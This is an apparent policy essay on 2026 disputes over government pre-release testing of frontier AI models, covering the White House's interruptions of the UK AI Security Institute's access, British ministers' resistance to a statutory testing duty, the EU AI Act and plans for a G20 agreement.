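Published criteria would help most against demands about a model's opinions. If the rules allowed officials to delay a model only because of its hacking ability, Heron's developer could refuse to discuss tariffs and show that the request had nothing to do with the review. The criteria would have to be narrow, because a rule against "harmful outputs" would let a later administration decide what counted as harmful.

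A deadline limits the loss that officials can threaten a company with by delaying a release. If each day of delay costs Heron's developer $5 million, a 30-day deadline caps the loss at $150 million. Without a deadline, the possible loss keeps growing. The deadline works only if the company may release the model when officials fail to answer in time. The June order sets a 30-day limit but creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

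An appeal requires a written decision with reasons, which an informal phone call does not produce. It also has to be quick. Commerce lifted the June ban after 18 days, so a slower appeal would have been decided after the ban ended. American censorship law offers a model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films before screening. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and act within a short fixed period, and that a court must be able to rule promptly. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argued that any licensing system for model weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Safeguards like those in *Freedman* would be useful for closed models too, whatever courts decide about speech.

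An independent tester would make it harder for politicians to invent or hide a danger. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models can be verified and independently audited. For CAISI, independence might mean a director with a fixed term and a right to publish unclassified findings without White House approval. Officials could still act on other evidence, as they did when Amazon reported a flaw in Fable, but they would have to explain any disagreement with their own testers.

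An executive order cannot secure these protections for long, because the next president can replace it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised Trump's order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and defends the result in court. Conner wanted a statute letting the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the decision. The FRONTIER Act contains some of these protections.

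Such a law would give the government an explicit power to block models, which opponents of licensing most want to avoid. It might still leave companies freer than they are now if it replaced the informal pressure, since a developer can challenge a written order more easily than a hint. But officials would keep their influence over federal contracts, export licences and prosecutions, and a company vulnerable on all three may do what officials ask even when the testing law would let it refuse.

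## London, July to December 2026: ministers resist a legal duty to test

British ministers also resisted a law on testing. Britain depends on foreign companies for frontier models, and ministers feared that the country would lose access to them if it made testing a legal duty. Concerns about political control had little to do with their resistance. In September the White House interrupted AISI's access even though Britain had no such law. In December ministers were still relying on the companies' consent to testing.

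### Expertise instead of a statute

On 8 July 2026, a week after Fable's return, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave evidence to the Commons Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne. The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal power to see models before their release. In his answer, recorded in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Narayan called legislation secondary and said he cared about the outcome, which was for Britain to be "pretty much the best place in the world" for assessing models' risks before release.

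He argued that, to his knowledge, no country, "certainly outside the United States", had obtained access to unreleased models through a statute. He added that, apart from the US, only Britain was testing closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He credited AISI's expertise for this, and asked what reason there was to switch to another method. He did not rule out a statute "at some point".

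The first fact is weak evidence, because few countries have tried. China may be an exception, since its regulators can withhold approval from a chatbot until it satisfies them. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots there, so China's rules don't prove that a statute can secure access to American models. The second fact is better evidence that companies find AISI worth working with. Yet Narayan also called Britain's ability to get models "very tenuous", which seems like a reason for a firmer arrangement.

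Maynard thought AISI was learning too little from its access. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both men may have been right, because AISI can evaluate a model without having time to finish the evaluation. A law could guarantee AISI a minimum testing period, which it can now only request.

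Maynard also quoted a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". Narayan replied that this scenario was unlikely but that he took it seriously. He agreed with Maynard's suggestion that Britain could not stop the release of a dangerous model, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. He therefore wanted the country to become more resilient instead of trying to contain the technology.

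But resilience is also a reason to require testing, because hospitals and water companies can prepare better if officials know what the next model can do.

### September: every option under consideration

Andy Burnham became prime minister later that month. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). The promotion gave Narayan more influence but did not change AISI's powers.

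Some parliamentarians wanted to go much further than testing. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's plans for AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, denying that he had sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosing an article he had written for *The Times*. He wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not say in his reply what would persuade it to choose one. Unless the government specifies this, Parliament cannot easily tell whether the voluntary system has failed.

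In public, Narayan was trying to keep a middle position. He told *Fortune* that countries should "harden and build defenses" against AI (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). Days later, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (Politics Home, 2026) reported that he wanted a position between "doomerism" and "boomerism". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that presented itself as a world leader on AI rules while struggling to agree how far they should go or which risks they should cover.

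### The White House asks to go first

On 24 September, the day after Narayan's letter, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which was also helping to run the unpublished American framework. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official pointed out that the developers were American, and said Washington had treated each new frontier model the same way. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

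Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, reported that AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had initially limited to American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access that month but said the institute had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

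The loss was therefore partial, and its extent is uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models that the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had withheld them.

Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request, but after the June ban Anthropic had little reason to risk angering the administration again. Britain had no special standing in June either, when White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

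It is reasonable to want to repair your own networks first when a new model can find unfixed flaws. That reason is less convincing when applied to AISI, which tests models on the companies' behalf and had helped check Fable's safeguards before its launch. While AISI waits, British officials cannot warn their own hospitals and banks.

If AISI tests second, it can easily end up not testing before release. Suppose Heron is again ready for testing three weeks before its launch. AISI has all three weeks if it starts alongside the Americans, but only one if it must wait for them to finish a 14-day review. A full 30-day American review would already postpone the launch, and the company would have to delay Heron a second time to give AISI any time to test.

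On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had relented and that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, described this as a softer stance on international safety work. The companies and the president's representatives did not immediately comment. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeated the *Telegraph*'s account that Narayan had lobbied privately for the change.

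Narayan could fairly count this as a success for his approach, since persuasion restored access within three weeks of Politico's story. But AISI had now lost access to Anthropic's newest models twice in four months, both times because of decisions in Washington. AISI's expertise alone does not protect its access, which depends on the American government's tolerance as well as the companies' goodwill.

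A British law might not have required Anthropic to give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which the company was offering only to American organisations. Parliament can set conditions for models that companies sell in Britain, but a duty tied to British sales would not have applied until the model reached British customers.

### Factory inspectors and AI testers

Narayan set out the government's policy in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the day after the *Telegraph*'s report. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, official transcript). Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, initially with four inspectors. He concluded that protecting people requires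 expert institutions as well as new laws.

He then described AISI as such an institution, with more than a hundred technical experts. The comparison supports his critics at least as much as it supports him. The 1833 inspectors succeeded where earlier laws had failed because they had legal powers, including the right to enter a factory without the owner's permission. AISI has far more experts than the inspectorate had at first, but it can test a model only if the developer agrees.

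Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not announce a duty to submit models for testing. According to Butcher, the government planned a narrower change, amending its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules for how operators of critical infrastructure report security breaches involving AI. An electricity company, for example, would have to tell officials about such an attack, but AI developers would have no new duty to let officials test future models, even if attackers had used an earlier one.

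The government was thus prepared to put binding duties on organisations that suffer attacks, many of them British, before it put any on the foreign companies whose models might make the attacks possible. This is consistent with Narayan's emphasis on resilience, and a British regulator can enforce these duties, but organisations can report a breach only after the attack has happened.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Neither breach reports nor tests of a model's abilities would remove that danger. If a thief took Heron in January, they would have it before the public did, whatever AISI concluded in February. Narayan was due to tell the companies to strengthen their security and to warn that they could not regulate themselves.

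### Metreweli and Reynolds

On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that AI tools had enabled an attack on Britain's benefits system. On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, warned at the Doha Forum in Qatar that autonomous tools, "trained in this time of tension", might create unprecedented danger (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*).

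*UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that Metreweli wanted independent testers to examine models before release, and that she addressed this request to developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai". *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as saying, "Released models cannot be recalled." She also wanted crisis hotlines with China, and pointed out that AISI receives 0.004% of global AI spending.

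The next day, on the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed making independent testing a legal duty. He said it was "not as easy" as to "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also said it would be counterproductive for Britain to take a legal step and lose access to frontier models as a result.

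Metreweli and Reynolds disagree less than they appear to, and a minister could hold both positions. Metreweli asked companies to accept testing and wanted it to become normal practice, but in her reported remarks she did not ask Parliament to compel them. Reynolds objected to compulsion and defended a system in which companies already let AISI test their models.

Metreweli's reason for wanting tests is still a problem for him, because a single uncooperative developer can do permanent damage by publishing its model's weights. In appealing to Shanghai, she recognised that AISI's arrangements with three American-owned companies leave such developers out. A British legal duty would also be hard to enforce against developers that do no business in Britain.

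### Reynolds's argument

Reynolds said that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, and concluded that this was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (quoted in Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) also reported the argument that British legislation can do only so much when development is concentrated in two countries. Reynolds added that much of the race is about competition between those two powers. Constantin paraphrased him as saying that having rules but nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

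He predicts that a British law would not slow frontier AI, because American and Chinese companies would keep developing it for the rest of the world. He also predicts that Britain would lose access to their models.

The first is almost certainly right, and it is a good answer to people who want Britain to stop the race alone. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same programme that AI training should pause, and no British law could make that happen. But a duty to test is mainly meant to find flaws and warn defenders, and neither requires Britain to control the pace of development in California.

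Britain does have companies to regulate, although Narayan had told the July hearing that none of them was incorporated or trained its models there. Google DeepMind has an American parent, but its headquarters are in London. OpenAI and Anthropic also have London offices and British customers. A court could fine these companies and expect them to pay, so Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

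In the prediction about lost access, "access" could mean either that developers sell their models to British businesses, hospitals and individuals, or that they let AISI examine the models early. A law might affect one without affecting the other.

### Would companies leave the British market?

Britain produces roughly 3% of the world's economic output. If Anthropic earns that share of its $65 billion in yearly sales there, its British sales are about $2 billion a year, or a little over $5 million a day. The true share could be well above or below 3%, but the comparison between leaving and waiting doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

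Suppose a British law gave AISI 14 days with each new model, and none of that time overlapped with the company's own tests. If Anthropic sold nothing in Britain while it waited, it would lose about $75 million. In practice it would lose much less, because customers would keep paying for its older models. Leaving Britain would cost it all of its British revenue, $2 billion a year, so a company that cared only about that revenue would wait.

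If Britain imposed a test, 20 other countries might copy it with slightly different rules, and a developer might abandon one medium-sized market to discourage the rest. It is much more likely, though, to launch late in Britain than not at all. A delay would do the most harm in cybersecurity, where a British bank could be waiting for a model that attackers elsewhere were already using. Parliament could reduce that risk by letting companies supply defenders before the test ended, as the American framework does with trusted partners.

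The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a test of Reynolds's prediction. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand access to a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, and continued to sell their models in Europe.

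Meta refused to sign. In 2024 it had also announced that it would not release a forthcoming model able to work with images in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main dispute with European regulators was over training on people's data. So companies do sometimes keep particular models out of a market because of its rules, but they have not abandoned the market.

Europe is an imperfect guide for Britain. The EU's economy is about five times as large, so companies will accept more to sell there. The EU's AI Act also relies mainly on developers to evaluate their own models, and does not require them to give officials every new model before release. European experience is good evidence that developers will accept legal duties and the risk of large fines, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a compulsory government test.

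But the companies that matter most already let AISI test their models. If Heron's developer normally lends it to AISI three weeks before launch, a law that required two weeks would not delay Heron. Reynolds would have to explain why the company would give up its British customers rather than accept a legal duty to do what it already does. The best explanation is that it would lose control of the terms, which is a real loss but seems small compared with losing a market.

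### Would AISI lose its early look?

According to Constantin, the *Guardian* reported that officials feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools. The Tony Blair Institute had given a similar warning in 2024. Under a regulator, engineers who now mention a weakness in a weekly meeting might consult a lawyer first.

AISI would lose valuable help from developers if that happened. A company can obey a duty to provide a model without helping testers understand it, and can hand over a version with its safeguards fully on unless the law says otherwise. By December AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. Testers learn more from such tests when the developer explains how to get the best performance from the model.

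Giving enforcement to another body, as the Tony Blair Institute proposed, would preserve some of this cooperation, and a narrow law would help too. If the only offence were selling a frontier model in Britain without first offering it to AISI for a fixed period, a company could admit a flaw without risking prosecution for it. The officials' argument is stronger against a regulator that could block releases or fine companies for bad results.

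The American government poses a harder problem. Suppose Britain required 14 days of access to Heron before its British launch, and the White House again asked the developer to keep it from AISI until the American review was over. The company could satisfy both governments by launching in Britain 14 days after that review ended. But if the White House objected to British testing altogether, the company would have to defy its own government or keep Heron off the British market. After the June ban, it would probably keep Heron off the market.

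This is the most persuasive version of Reynolds's objection, and it depends more on American politics than on companies' commercial interests. It also weakens his defence of the present arrangement. The White House interrupted AISI's access in September although no British law had provoked it, so avoiding a law does not guarantee access. A statute would give Britain a right against companies that sell there, but not against the United States.

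### The plan for the G20

Ministers' alternative is an international agreement. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. According to Butcher, Burnham promised at the United Nations in September to use the presidency to pursue common safety standards. On 30 November, Burnham said nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Metreweli also said in Doha that Britain would use the presidency to push for a global agreement (Inquisitr, *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI*, 2026).

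The plan fits well with Reynolds's view that no single country can regulate frontier AI. If that is right, the two countries where companies build it have to take part, and both belong to the G20. A common rule would also remove most of the commercial reason to avoid Britain, since a developer would gain little by moving to another country with the same test.

Agreement will be hard to reach. The G20 decides by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so the US or China could block a strong text or sign it and do nothing. President Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves. Burnham's principle of human control is easier to accept than a duty to test because it does not specify who examines a model, when, or what happens after a bad result.

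The Straits Times reported that on 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Governments might agree to share such reports sooner than they agree on testing before release, because a report reveals less about a company's model and does not delay its release.

AISI could also do useful work without a treaty. In his October speech Narayan gave it a significant role in shaping technical standards, and said it would publish its first views on them that afternoon. If several governments accepted the same test, a developer could have its model tested once instead of in each country. That would answer part of the complaint about delay and make AISI's results harder for a foreign government to ignore. This arrangement would work only if officials trusted one another enough to share results, including some that the American government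 now classifies.

If Britain waits for an agreement through 2027, about 24 more American models will appear in that time, at the pace Neil Chilson counted in the spring. To prepare for an agreement in the meantime, Parliament could pass a narrow duty to offer models for testing and let ministers bring it into force only when the United States or the EU had a comparable rule. This would avoid the unilateral step that Reynolds opposes, although American officials might still resent it. A successful G20 agreement would probably require British legislation anyway, because a promise between governments does not by itself oblige a company to hand over its model.
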